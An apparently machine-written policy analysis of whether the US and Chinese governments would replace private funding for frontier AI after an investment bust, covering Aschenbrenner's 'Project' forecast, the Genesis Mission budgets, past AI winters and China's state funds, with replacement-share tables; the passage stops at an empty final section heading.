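# Whether governments and China would keep pushing toward AGI after a private AI bust

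## Why would states carry on after private investors withdraw?

Private companies pay for most of the work on the world's most capable AI systems. Firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet build the data centres, laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the models, and shareholders and lenders fund much of what customer revenue does not cover. If that money stopped, development might slow for years. Governments, especially those of the United States and China, might instead fund the work themselves, because their officials regard advanced AI as too important to military and economic power to leave unfinished.

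Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a policy report on a government-run effort, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive areas. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who forecast such an effort in 2024, uses a somewhat looser standard. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, interprets him as meaning AI that automates complex knowledge work at or above human level. Frontier AI is a narrower and more practical term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the work of training their successors. A government can buy a great deal of AI, from translation tools to targeting software, without paying for any frontier AI.

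A market crash is a sharp fall in the share prices or valuations of AI companies. A private AI bust is a large and lasting fall in private money for frontier AI. A crash can happen without a bust, as happened in 2026. On 30 October, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors feared that the largest technology firms were overspending. Those firms were not cutting back. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX planned capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, of as much as $828 billion for the year. By October, the first four had plans for about $740 billion, compared with up to $720 billion during an earlier slump in June (Veiga, 2026, *AI stock slump raises the question if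 investors are just taking profits*). Shares fell again on 5 November, leaving the Nasdaq Composite 11.9% below its October record (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*).

These totals include data centres that serve customers as well as those that train new models, so they are only indirect evidence that training continued. They also show how a crash could turn into a bust. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that four of the five firms spent more cash in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Alphabet was raising $80 billion in cash by selling shares, and Amazon had sold $54 billion of bonds. When share prices fall, a company that funds construction this way raises less from selling shares, and lenders who lose confidence charge higher interest.

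### The argument in steps

The case for expecting states to carry on has five parts:

1. Investors and lenders stop paying for frontier AI.
2. Officials still believe that advanced AI decides military and economic power.
3. Idle chips, data centres and researchers become cheap.
4. Governments buy them or direct their use.
5. Frontier work continues.

*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, describes how investors might withdraw and asset prices fall. Even in a bust confined to the AI sector, Ramzanali expects the largest data-centre owners to halt construction, lay off staff and pause research that won't soon make a profit. Smaller companies that rent out computing capacity and the special-purpose vehicles that own some data centres could go bankrupt, and courts might auction their assets at steep discounts. In his worse case, the losses spread to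 banks, insurers and pension funds, as in 2008, and governments would then have many other demands on their money.

What officials believe is also an empirical question, but it is harder to observe. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) reports that in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress set up a Manhattan Project-like programme for AGI. Budgets are better evidence of officials' beliefs than recommendations, which commit no money. Officials may also want to rescue the industry for reasons largely unrelated to AGI. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for AI infrastructure, then backed away from the idea after a public outcry. Weeks later David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that AI investment accounted for half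 of GDP growth and that a reversal would risk recession. Matthew Scherer, who cites both remarks in the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, expects open pleas for a bailout once the bubble bursts, and denies that the industry is strategically important at all. A government that shared Sacks's worry could guarantee loans or buy shares without training any models.

Whether governments would buy the idle assets is a political forecast. The weakest step in the argument is the last one, because a state that owned the assets need not continue frontier work. None of the following proposals for public ownership predicts what governments will do. Ramzanali wants public bodies to buy stranded data centres cheaply and turn them into a public cloud, partly for researchers. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that any public bailout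 should mean nationalization. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would run the two companies' product development like a national laboratory and their computing like a public utility. They would also limit training to what the public benefit justifies, bring pay into line with the civil service and give up the pursuit of AGI, which they call "fanciful". Their plan would put the leading laboratories under state ownership and deliberately shrink frontier work.

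A government could respond to a bust by supporting share prices, funding useful AI, or paying to train ever more capable general models. Only the last continues the push toward AGI, and the amount spent matters too. The replacement share is the fraction of the lost private spending on frontier AI that a government makes up. If private spending falls by *L* and the government adds *G* that it would not otherwise have spent, the replacement share is *G*/*L*, and total spending falls by *L* − *G*. For example, if private spending drops from 100 to 30 and the government adds 35, the replacement share is one half and total spending is 65.

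The Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of US GDP at their peak, which would be about $100 billion a year today, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Schneier and Sanders put Congress's entire research and development portfolio at about $200 billion. If the five firms' capex halved, the loss would be $414 billion. A programme on Apollo's scale would replace about a quarter of the lost frontier spending if the whole $414 billion were frontier spending, and nearly all of it if only a quarter were. The published capex totals do not show which case is closer to the truth, so any confident claim about "replacing" private AI money should say what counts as frontier spending.

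Cheap chips would help a government, but the saving would mostly be a one-time one. It would still have to pay for electricity, salaries and the next generation of hardware every year, and a frontier model loses much of its value within months, when a newer one appears. But if governments replaced only part of the lost private spending, development would slow without necessarily stopping, because some private spending would survive a bust and researchers would keep finding ways to train better models with the same hardware.

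### A forecast built on success

The best-known forecast of a state takeover is in chapter IV, "The Project", of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected a government-led AGI effort, which he calls "The Project", to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. He insists that he is describing what will happen, whether or not it is desirable.

In his scenario, the trigger is a series of leaps in what AI can do. Each leap persuades more scientists, executives and officials, until they agree that AGI is close and that systems much smarter than humans ("superintelligence") will soon follow. Frightening demonstrations, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons or one that hacks critical systems on its own, speed this up. The discovery that Chinese spies have penetrated the American laboratories might do the same. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre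 around 2026 or 2027.

He cites two precedents for such a sudden change. In early 2020 American officials played down Covid-19, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The government took longer to commit to the atomic bomb. Einstein's letter reached President Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941.

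Aschenbrenner says the Project need not involve literal nationalization and compares it to the Defense Department's relations with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Cloud companies, AI laboratories and the government would form a joint venture, perhaps through defense contracts, and the laboratories would agree to merge more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Civilian applications would return to private companies once the initial danger had passed, much as Boeing used what it learned building bombers to make the 707 airliner.

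He thinks the state must be in charge because superintelligence would overturn the military balance and might make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and no chief executive should command such a weapon. He also argues that only a government could protect a model's weights, the trained numbers that amount to a copy of the system, from a determined Chinese effort to steal them. He considers this reason nearly sufficient by itself. A state would be needed, too, to negotiate and enforce limits on other countries' systems. He cites safety as well, though he is not very confident that a government would be competent.

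Aschenbrenner's account does not cover a bust. He expected AI to bring the big technology companies more than $100 billion a year in revenue, and some of them to be worth $10 trillion. He also thought soaring valuations would help alert the government by making people take AI seriously, as the stock-market collapse of 2020 did with Covid. By the same logic, officials would see AI as less urgent if valuations collapsed, and people who had warned about powerful AI might look like alarmists for a few years.

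His forecast applies to a bust only if officials judge AI by what the systems can do, and keep to that judgement even after investors lose faith in the profits. How plausible this is depends on why investors left. Schneier and Sanders describe a bust in which the technology works, but rival models perform alike, and open and Chinese competitors give away similar models within months, before any company can recover the cost of training. Investors could then be right to leave even though military leaders still had good reason to want the technology. If investors left because new models had stopped improving, officials would also have reason to lose confidence.

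### Defence work after a bust

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) attributes a possible bust to an unclear route to profit and a plateau in the performance of language models. Progress during 2026 has made the plateau argument outdated, but the profit problem remains and is enough to support most of the article's scenario.

In this scenario, American AI companies cut staff, raise prices and shift from uncertain consumer markets to defence and national security, where government spending is reliable. The Pentagon had already awarded contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2025. China would be less exposed because its developers draw on state investment and subsidies as well as private capital, and have favoured smaller, cheaper open models. They could then win customers in developing countries whom Western firms had priced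 out.

This is stronger evidence that states would remain involved than that they would keep pushing toward AGI. The article predicts that American firms will sell autonomous weapons and tools for intelligence analysis. A defence ministry can commission those from existing models, and a supplier short of cash has good reason to adapt an old model before training a new one. China's advantage is also in cheap, practical systems. Both governments could therefore spend heavily on AI with a replacement share close to zero.

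### Control without a Manhattan Project

Others expect the US government to gain control step by step, which is known as soft nationalization. Officials would add contracts, security clearances, inspections, board seats or permits for large training runs as particular worries arose. They would take full ownership only as a last resort, mainly because it would be impractical. Frontier AI has tens of thousands of participants and more than $1 trillion of private funding, and several of the leading laboratories are part of companies that no government could easily afford to buy.

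This objection has limited force against Aschenbrenner, since he too expects something closer to defence contracting than to expropriation. A bust would also weaken it by making companies cheaper to buy, and the American precedents for large takeovers are mostly rescues: the bankrupt north-eastern railways that became Conrail in 1976, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, and General Motors in 2009. In each case, though, the government was preserving an existing service or employer. Most instruments of soft nationalization also cost little. Inspections and permits give officials a say over training runs that somebody else has to fund, so government control could grow a great deal after a bust while frontier spending collapsed.

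Tabarrok (2024) raises a more basic objection in *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable*. He accepts Aschenbrenner's claims that AGI is feasible and essential to military competition, but denies that a state project must follow. Militaries also depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computing, yet no government ran a Manhattan Project for any of them. Except in the case of nuclear weapons, militaries buy such inputs on open markets and keep only the last stages of production secret. For example, an adversary with plenty of electric power still cannot build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers.

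Tabarrok thinks that whether governments restrict access to AGI or simply buy it depends on how much must be added to a model to make it militarily useful. If AGI works like an army that obeys any command, governments will lock everyone else out. If it is "intelligence on tap", they can buy it and supply the secret context themselves. He took his evidence for the second view from Aschenbrenner's own essay, where GPT-4 solved about 2% of a set of real software tasks alone and 14–23% inside Devin, a program that gave it tools and a workflow.

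One reply is that a small team can copy such scaffolding cheaply within months. The hard part is building the enormous computing cluster and training the model on it, as enriching uranium was the hard part of making the bomb. A thief who takes the weights skips that part, so a government has good reason to guard the model itself. This reply answers Tabarrok's point about secrecy better than his point about money. Electricity companies had paying customers throughout, so armies never had to pay to keep the generators running. After a private AI bust, a defence ministry might have to choose between funding the next model and continuing to use the last one. If Tabarrok is right about where military value lies, the last one would often be good enough.

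### When governments cut first

Governments have lost interest in AI before, during the periods known as AI winters. In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI by the applied mathematician James Lighthill, who concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. A central difficulty was combinatorial explosion. Programs that worked on toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew exponentially. British funding shrank, and only a few universities kept substantial programmes.

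DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded open-ended AI research generously in the 1960s. After 1969, Congress pressed it to favour work with a direct military purpose. The agency cut back, and it did not fund a successor to its five-year speech understanding programme when that ended in 1976.

Competition with Japan brought government money back to AI in the 1980s. Japan launched its Fifth Generation computer project in 1982, and the following year Britain began the Alvey Programme and DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative. But the rivalry did not protect these budgets for long. The nearest historical case to a private AI bust came in the late 1980s, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed and investors withdrew. At about the same time, new management at DARPA cut AI spending, even though Japan's project was still running, because it had decided that expert systems,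 programs built on hand-written rules, had little further to go.

The AI winters are evidence against the simple claim that states persist because the stakes are high. Officials in London and Washington had heard large promises about AI, and they cut its budget when the programs disappointed them. The comparison is weaker for a bust that begins with debt or price competition, because officials deciding what to fund would then have working models to look at. But continuing would also be harder than in the 1970s, when governments paid for most AI research and only had to renew existing budgets. After a private bust, they would have to find new money, on a scale that no government has yet spent on AI.

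## Would the US government replace the lost private money?

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025, is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI project. It aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, not to build AGI. The Department of Energy (DOE), which oversees 17 national laboratories, led the programme at first. By July 2026 the White House had taken the lead and more than 15 agencies were contributing, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

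### What the Genesis Mission pays for

Most of the early money went into the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that gives researchers access to DOE's supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools. DOE described its two main parts in *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). The American Science Cloud stores and distributes models and data, and the Transformational AI Models Consortium builds new models for science and engineering. DOE began with 26 research challenges, including fusion power, water forecasting and safeguarding nuclear materials. In July the agencies added others, from childhood cancer to the design of weapon components.

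The planned work is narrower than some of the official language implies. The executive order calls for American dominance in AI development, and DOE expects the consortium to build "self-improving AI models". But IFP, a Washington innovation policy think tank, expects many of the challenges to need specialised models, such as one trained on nuclear clean-up operations. It advises DOE to think carefully before building any new model, because companies already lead in AI for science. IFP also objects to the order's comparison with the Manhattan Project, which had a single goal.

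Genesis relies on the same companies that a bust would hit. At least 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed agreements with DOE in the programme's first months. DOE expects them to contribute computing power, use of their models or technical help. In return, it offers access to its data and facilities. An AI company that was running out of cash would have little computing power to contribute. DOE would then have to pay for the models, keep using old ones or train its own, and the programme has no budget for training frontier models.

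Genesis would still give a future government a useful base for frontier work. DOE already has large computing sites, scientists with security clearances, and long experience of classified research. If Congress wanted a state programme to train general models, it would mainly have to supply the money, since it could use DOE instead of first creating a new agency.

### How much of the money is new

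DOE announced the first awards, worth more than $320 million, in December 2025. In March 2026 it invited research teams to apply for another $293 million. The smaller awards provide $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and the larger ones provide $6 million to $15 million over three years (*Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*, Department of Energy, 2026), so neither total is an annual budget.

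Most of this money was not new either. IFP traces it to DOE's regular appropriations, some of it for work the department's Office of Science was already funding. The 2025 tax law added $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the agency that maintains nuclear weapons. Even if all $265 million went to the first two rounds, it would make up less than half of their $613 million.

The largest figure came in July 2026, when the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments. Skinner (2026), writing for the science-policy organisation SSTI, describes this as up to $5 billion for 278 DOE research awards, but the White House describes it as the combined commitments of many agencies. The White House's description fits the award sizes better, because 278 awards at the March maximum of $15 million each would total only $4.2 billion.

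Skinner also reports that the National Science Foundation promised $400 million over four years for 20 automated laboratories. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, expected to commit more than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The White House did not divide the $5 billion by year or say how much would come from agencies' existing budgets.

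On the day of the July summit, the Department of Energy (2026) also announced more than $800 million in commitments from outside partners. These included computing credits, access to models, cloud services, expertise and some direct funding. Much of this comes from the AI industry, so a bust would put it at risk along with other private spending.

Congress has been cautious about adding money. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $1.2 billion for a new DOE Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would oversee Genesis and build AI supercomputers. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) shows that the money would have come from unspent funds in the 2021 infrastructure law. The request would also have cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, so the net increase would have been only about $90 million.

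The House Appropriations Committee gave the new office nothing and raised the Office of Science's budget to $8.5 billion instead. It supported Genesis but asked for more detail on costs and infrastructure, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). In April, DOE's chief of staff, Carl Coe, said the department needed "a lot more" money but found it hard to say how much (FedScoop, *Energy needs 'a lot more' funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release its own version of the energy bill until 12 November.

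By early December Congress had enacted only a stopgap for fiscal 2027, which does not give Genesis a full-year budget. Trump signed it on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026), and it funds agencies at fiscal 2026 levels until 11 December (Harvard University, *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11*, 2026). Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, expected another stopgap lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). On 3 December Senate Republican leaders took a first step toward combining a stopgap with the annual defence policy bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*).

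### What it would take to cover a halving

In March 2026, Ramzanali put the year's expected capex at Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at about $700 billion. The calculation below uses Quiroz-Gutierrez's later figure of $828 billion, which counts SpaceX in place of Oracle.

The published Genesis figures give only a rough estimate of annual federal spending. The total is $2.6 billion, counting the War Department's $1.3 billion for fiscal 2027, the $1.2 billion requested for the new DOE office and a quarter of the National Science Foundation's $400 million. That equals 0.3% of the five companies' capex, and it includes money the House committee refused. If agencies spent the entire $5 billion in one year, the share would be 0.6%.

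If capex halved, $414 billion a year would be lost. To replace it, Congress would each year have to appropriate more than eight times DOE's fiscal 2026 budget of $49 billion, or about twice the whole federal research portfolio.

Only part of that loss would be frontier spending. The table shows what share of the lost frontier spending federal money would replace, depending on how much of the total loss supported frontier AI. It is based on the very generous assumption that all the federal money is new and goes to frontier work.

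| Part of capex that supports frontier AI | Annual loss if it halves | Replaced by $2.6 billion a year | Replaced by $5 billion a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | $414 billion | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| One quarter | $104 billion | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| One tenth | $41 billion | 6.3% | 12.1% |

These are upper limits. Genesis mostly funds scientific applications, largely with money that agencies already had, so it would replace almost none of the lost private funding for frontier training. Capex also leaves out running costs such as salaries and electricity.

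The last row is the most favourable case for a state takeover. If only a tenth of the capex supports frontier work, Congress could cover the loss with $41 billion a year. That is less than DOE's current budget and well within what the country has spent on past national projects, but it is more than eight times the total announced in July.

### Shares and loans

A government can also support companies outside its research budget, for example by taking stakes in them. On 5 June 2026 Trump said that the United States might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and spoke of "a partnership in this revolution". Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, places the remark amid growing anger among Trump's supporters over AI's threat to jobs and the power of a few technologists. Senator Bernie Sanders had argued for public ownership days earlier. Other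 proposals would use AI shares to create a national wealth fund or pay a dividend to taxpayers. These plans are meant to share the gains of a boom, so they would lose much of their appeal if there were no gains.

A government stake would give an AI company money for training only if the government bought newly issued shares. If the company gave the shares away, it would receive no cash, and if the government bought them from existing investors, the money would go to those investors. OpenAI has reportedly offered 5% of the company, which would be worth $42 billion at the $840 billion valuation that the Open Markets Institute gives for early 2026. After a bust, selling the same 5% would raise far less.

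Loans could provide much more. Ramzanali says the federal government supplied trillions of dollars in loans, guarantees and securities purchases in the 2008 crisis, through more than 20 programmes created by Congress and the Federal Reserve's own measures. Guarantees also need smaller appropriations than grants, because US budget rules generally count the expected loss, not the full loan. If officials expected to lose 10% on $414 billion of guaranteed loans, the budget cost would be about $41 billion. If they expected to lose half, which is plausible for an industry that private lenders had just abandoned, it would be $207 billion.

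A data-centre owner might use a guaranteed loan to repay old debts or finish a building rather than to fund new training runs. For frontier work to continue, the government would have to make such runs a condition of the loan, or lend to a laboratory that already planned them.

Opponents of a bailout disagree about how far the damage from a bust would spread. Scherer, in the Open Markets Institute's report, argues that the collapse of technology companies would not carry a risk of financial contagion comparable to that of a banking collapse. Ramzanali also opposes a bailout, but he takes contagion seriously because private credit funds have lent money from pensions and life insurance to build data centres. If he is right, officials would face strong pressure to intervene, but they could relieve much of it by rescuing the lenders and insurers and letting the AI laboratories fail.

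A rescue would also be politically difficult. *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that the Obama administration suffered for years because voters thought it had rescued bankers but not ordinary people, and that Democrats should refuse the AI industry the same help. Democrats won the House of Representatives in November 2026 and will take control in January, so their view matters for any rescue that needs new legislation. The Federal Reserve can make emergency loans without a new vote in Congress, but it does so to steady the financial system and has no mandate to fund AI research.

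### Orders and purchases

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the federal government direct industry to produce goods it considers critical to national security. Officials can require a company to fill a government order before its other orders, and can offer loans or purchase commitments to expand production. President Biden used the act in 2023 to make AI developers report on their largest training runs. The September stopgap funding bill extended the act (ASA, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*).

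The power to have its orders filled first helps the government most when goods are scarce. During a boom, it could use this power to get chips for a supercomputer before Amazon or Microsoft got theirs. After a bust, there would probably be chips to spare, and the government would still have to pay for what it ordered. The act's loans and purchase commitments would help more, but they too depend on money from Congress.

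Buying failed companies would do more to keep their research teams together. The most direct proposal is Schneier and Sanders's nationalization plan. They cite public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as evidence that governments can do such work. But they accept that researchers who want more than civil-service pay can leave for any private laboratory that still offers it, and many of the best might go. The plan would also deliberately shrink frontier work, so it would replace some of the lost private money but far from all of it.

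Ramzanali's plan for a public cloud would mainly preserve computing power. Researchers could use the stranded data centres to run existing models or train modest new ones, but the government would need a separate budget for training frontier models. He also wants Congress to sustain AI research for public purposes when companies stop funding it.

Another of his proposals would make it harder for private frontier spending to recover. He wants to separate companies that develop AI models from those that own data centres, much as the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated commercial from investment banking. Cloud companies and chipmakers are among the largest investors in OpenAI and Anthropic. If Congress stopped them from funding model developers, the developers would have to find other backers soon after a crash, when few would be willing to invest, and the government would have more lost funding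 to replace.

### The government's own finances

A bust would also weaken the government's ability to replace the lost money. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, warned in *Foreign Policy* in August 2026 that it would damage public finances and defence investment. According to Ramzanali's figures, AI-related investment accounted for more than 90% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, and a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust could destroy more than $20 trillion of household wealth. Tax receipts from profits and share sales would fall while spending on unemployment benefits rose.

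The defence budget already has other claims on it. In the December negotiations, lawmakers discussed money to replace munitions used in the war with Iran, and the White House wanted more for Golden Dome, its missile-defence programme. A defence department with less money might protect funding for weapons it had already ordered and delay an AI training programme whose military value was less certain.

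Governments often borrow more in a recession, so public spending on science does not always fall when revenue does. The 2009 stimulus act gave about $10 billion to the National Institutes of Health and $3 billion to the National Science Foundation. These grants were temporary and together made up less than 2% of the nearly $800 billion package. Even if only a quarter of AI capex supports frontier work, replacing the frontier funding lost if capex halved would cost eight times as much each year as those two grants combined.

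## Would China keep funding frontier AI?

After a private AI bust, China's government could use existing channels to get public money to technology companies. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to the country's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). State banks lend to AI companies, and state-owned telecoms operators build data centres. But very little of this money appears to pay for training frontier models.

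### How state money reaches AI companies

Much of China's state funding for AI passes through government guidance funds, which steer public and private capital toward chosen industries. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts their committed capital at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion), built up over two decades. Nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023.

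The national funds rarely choose companies directly. In the 100-billion-yuan venture capital fund that Beijing launched within a year of its January 2025 AI fund, a national company finances three regional funds, which finance smaller funds typically run by private managers. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before their next review, and many require a company to invest in their area in return for funding. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals also let investors demand their money back, with interest, if the company misses a target such as a listing date. Wang concludes that money with a 20-year horizon at the top often reaches companies with a demand for returns within three to five years. Those terms suit a robot maker with a product to sell better than a laboratory that expects to lose money on several generations of general models.

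Local governments also spread the money widely. Government venture funds put $912 billion into AI and other strategic industries over a decade, according to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a research brief from Stanford's SCCEI. The funds invest in poorer regions that private investors avoid and in firms that have produced less software, although those firms grow faster afterwards. This may be good regional policy, but frontier training needs large sums concentrated in a few places.

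Private investors have already pulled back from China once. As relations with the United States worsened, foreign investors' share of Chinese venture deals fell from 54.8% by value in 2018 to roughly 20% in 2023. New financial rules and a crackdown on internet companies drove away domestic money too. By 2024 state-owned capital made up 82% of new commitments to venture funds, but Wang also reports that total venture fundraising that year was the lowest in almost a decade. State money replaced only part of what private investors had withdrawn, so the replacement share described earlier was well below one.

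### Chips before models

The largest sums go to semiconductors. The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first phase, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. It has invested in manufacturers such as SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and in their equipment suppliers. Its three phases total more than 11 times the 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) in the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which two ministries set up in January 2025.

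The AI fund covers computing power, data and applications, with an emphasis on robots and self-driving vehicles, and training models is not its main purpose either. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* likewise finds that the heaviest state support goes to chips, while Beijing relies on large technology companies for some of the software. Chips are far ahead by fund size, though this is only a rough measure of the split because one company may make both models and applications.

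State money reaches China's frontier labs. DeepSeek, the best known, raised more than $7 billion in June 2026, the largest single round in the history of Chinese AI. The national AI fund contributed 1 billion yuan, about 2% of the total, according to 金融界's *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026). The fund was the only outside investor to receive voting rights and the only one allowed to sell its stake within five years. Founder Liang Wenfeng was expected to put in 20 billion yuan of his own money, the internet company Tencent 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL 5 billion.

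The fund's billion yuan bought at most about 0.3% of DeepSeek, which was valued at more than $50 billion. The investment gave the state a formal voice in the company but paid for little of its work. Chen also lists the state as an investor in Zhipu, another leading laboratory, now called Z.ai. Z.ai and Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, belong to an AI cluster in Beijing. DIGITIMES's *Beijing's AI 'golden circle' draws Moonshot, Z.ai, US$14B in funding* (2026) attributes the cluster's growth to talent, capital and policy support close to the central government.

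### The crash of 2026

In the summer of 2026 Chinese AI shares began to fall much faster than American ones. The STAR50, an index of large companies on Shanghai's technology board, lost 40% in less than four months, erasing about $480 billion in market value, according to The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026). Traders blamed high prices, tax bills and the threat of American bans on Chinese data-centre equipment. Even after the fall, the index traded at about 100 times its companies' past annual earnings, compared with about 30 for the Nasdaq 100.

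State-backed investors sold shares during the rally to restrain it, then bought during the fall. On 27 November the State Council, China's cabinet, promised a larger role for the "national team", the state-backed investors that buy shares to steady the market. The STAR50 rose by more than 15% that day. Yicai Global's *China to Give Greater Role to State-Backed Funds to Steady Capital Market* reports that large investors, including the national team, had been buying since October, and that exchange-traded funds holding shares had taken in nearly 800 billion yuan ($120 billion). Central Huijin, the state investment company at the centre of the effort, may also be able to borrow from the central bank.

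These purchases were more than 13 times the size of the national AI fund, but they paid for almost no AI research, because index ETFs buy existing shares. Half of the 800 billion yuan went into funds that track broad indexes of large companies, including banks and consumer brands. DeepSeek has no listed shares for the national team to buy.

Higher share prices can still help AI companies that sell new shares. This matters more in China than in the United States, where the largest firms have turned to bonds. Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that the Chinese chipmaker Biren was trying to raise about $510 million from new shares in October. On 25 November, its share price fell by 24.7%. If the national team had kept the price up, Biren could have raised the same sum by selling fewer shares. But Biren, which makes chips rather than AI models,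 would have decided how to spend the money.

The crash is only a partial test of what Beijing would do in a bust, because private investors kept funding frontier AI. In October DeepSeek doubled the target for its next round from 50 billion to about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion), according to a Chinese newspaper report cited in Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). The money was for model training, computing power and staff, and the largest prospective investors were again Tencent and CATL. DeepSeek did not comment. Manus, a maker of AI agents, raised more than $500 million in the same month. Beijing therefore did not have to choose between funding the laboratories and letting them shrink. It did act to steady share prices, and state funds also increased their support for Hua Hong, a chipmaker that was expanding production of older types of chip.

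### How long private money can last

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, gives the fullest account of how Chinese AI companies pay for their growth. Rhodium surveyed 13 companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and three state-owned telecoms operators. It expected capital spending on AI infrastructure to rise by 103% in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. The forecast predates much of the fall in share prices, so it does not show whether companies kept to their plans afterwards. Tencent and Alibaba warned in November that new American restrictions on renting overseas data centres would slow their AI growth.

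China's build-out is about 15–20% the size of the American one, and it too is funded with money that the companies are not earning from AI. Chinese models bring in about $10.7 billion a year, less than 8% of the year's capex. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had free cash flow (cash left over after running costs and investment) of 170 billion yuan in 2025, but negative 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Their older businesses, such as online shopping and advertising, cover part of the gap, but these depend on Chinese household spending, whose growth has slowed. The rest comes mainly from bank loans and share sales, and Rhodium thinks continued expansion probably depends on the stock market.

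Many analysts treat the shortage of advanced chips as China's main constraint, but Logan Wright, who co-wrote the report, expects finance to be "probably more decisive" in the long run (Stan 2026, *China's AI financing gap*). Liang has said of his own laboratory, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." His October fundraising may ease the problem for a while, but analysts quoted by Global Times expected the next generation of models to need several times as much computing power.

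If the 932 billion yuan halved, China would lose 466 billion yuan of AI investment a year. The table applies the previous section's US assumptions about frontier spending to China. It also assumes, very generously, that the national AI fund has spent nothing so far and would put all 60 billion yuan into frontier work, either within one year or evenly over five.

| Part of capex that supports frontier AI | Annual loss if it halves | Replaced by 12 billion yuan a year | Replaced by 60 billion yuan in one year |
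|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 466 billion yuan | 2.6% | 12.9% |
| One quarter | 117 billion yuan | 10.3% | 51.5% |
| One tenth | 47 billion yuan | 25.8% | All |

China's existing fund would go further toward replacing private AI spending than the Genesis Mission would, largely because China has less of that spending to replace. It would still run out quickly, since DeepSeek alone was seeking more money in October than the fund's entire capital.

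Beijing could also use the banks. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* lists the state-dominated banking system among the main sources of AI finance, alongside company investment, government budgets, and equity markets with their state-backed funds. Officials who wanted a laboratory to continue could press banks to lend to it rather than fund it entirely from the budget. The government could also instruct the three telecoms operators to keep building. Private and state money are therefore harder to separate in China, and "private" spending might fall less than assumed in the table. Rhodium nonetheless expects any extra state investment to go mainly to chips rather than to frontier laboratories.

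### Idle data centres

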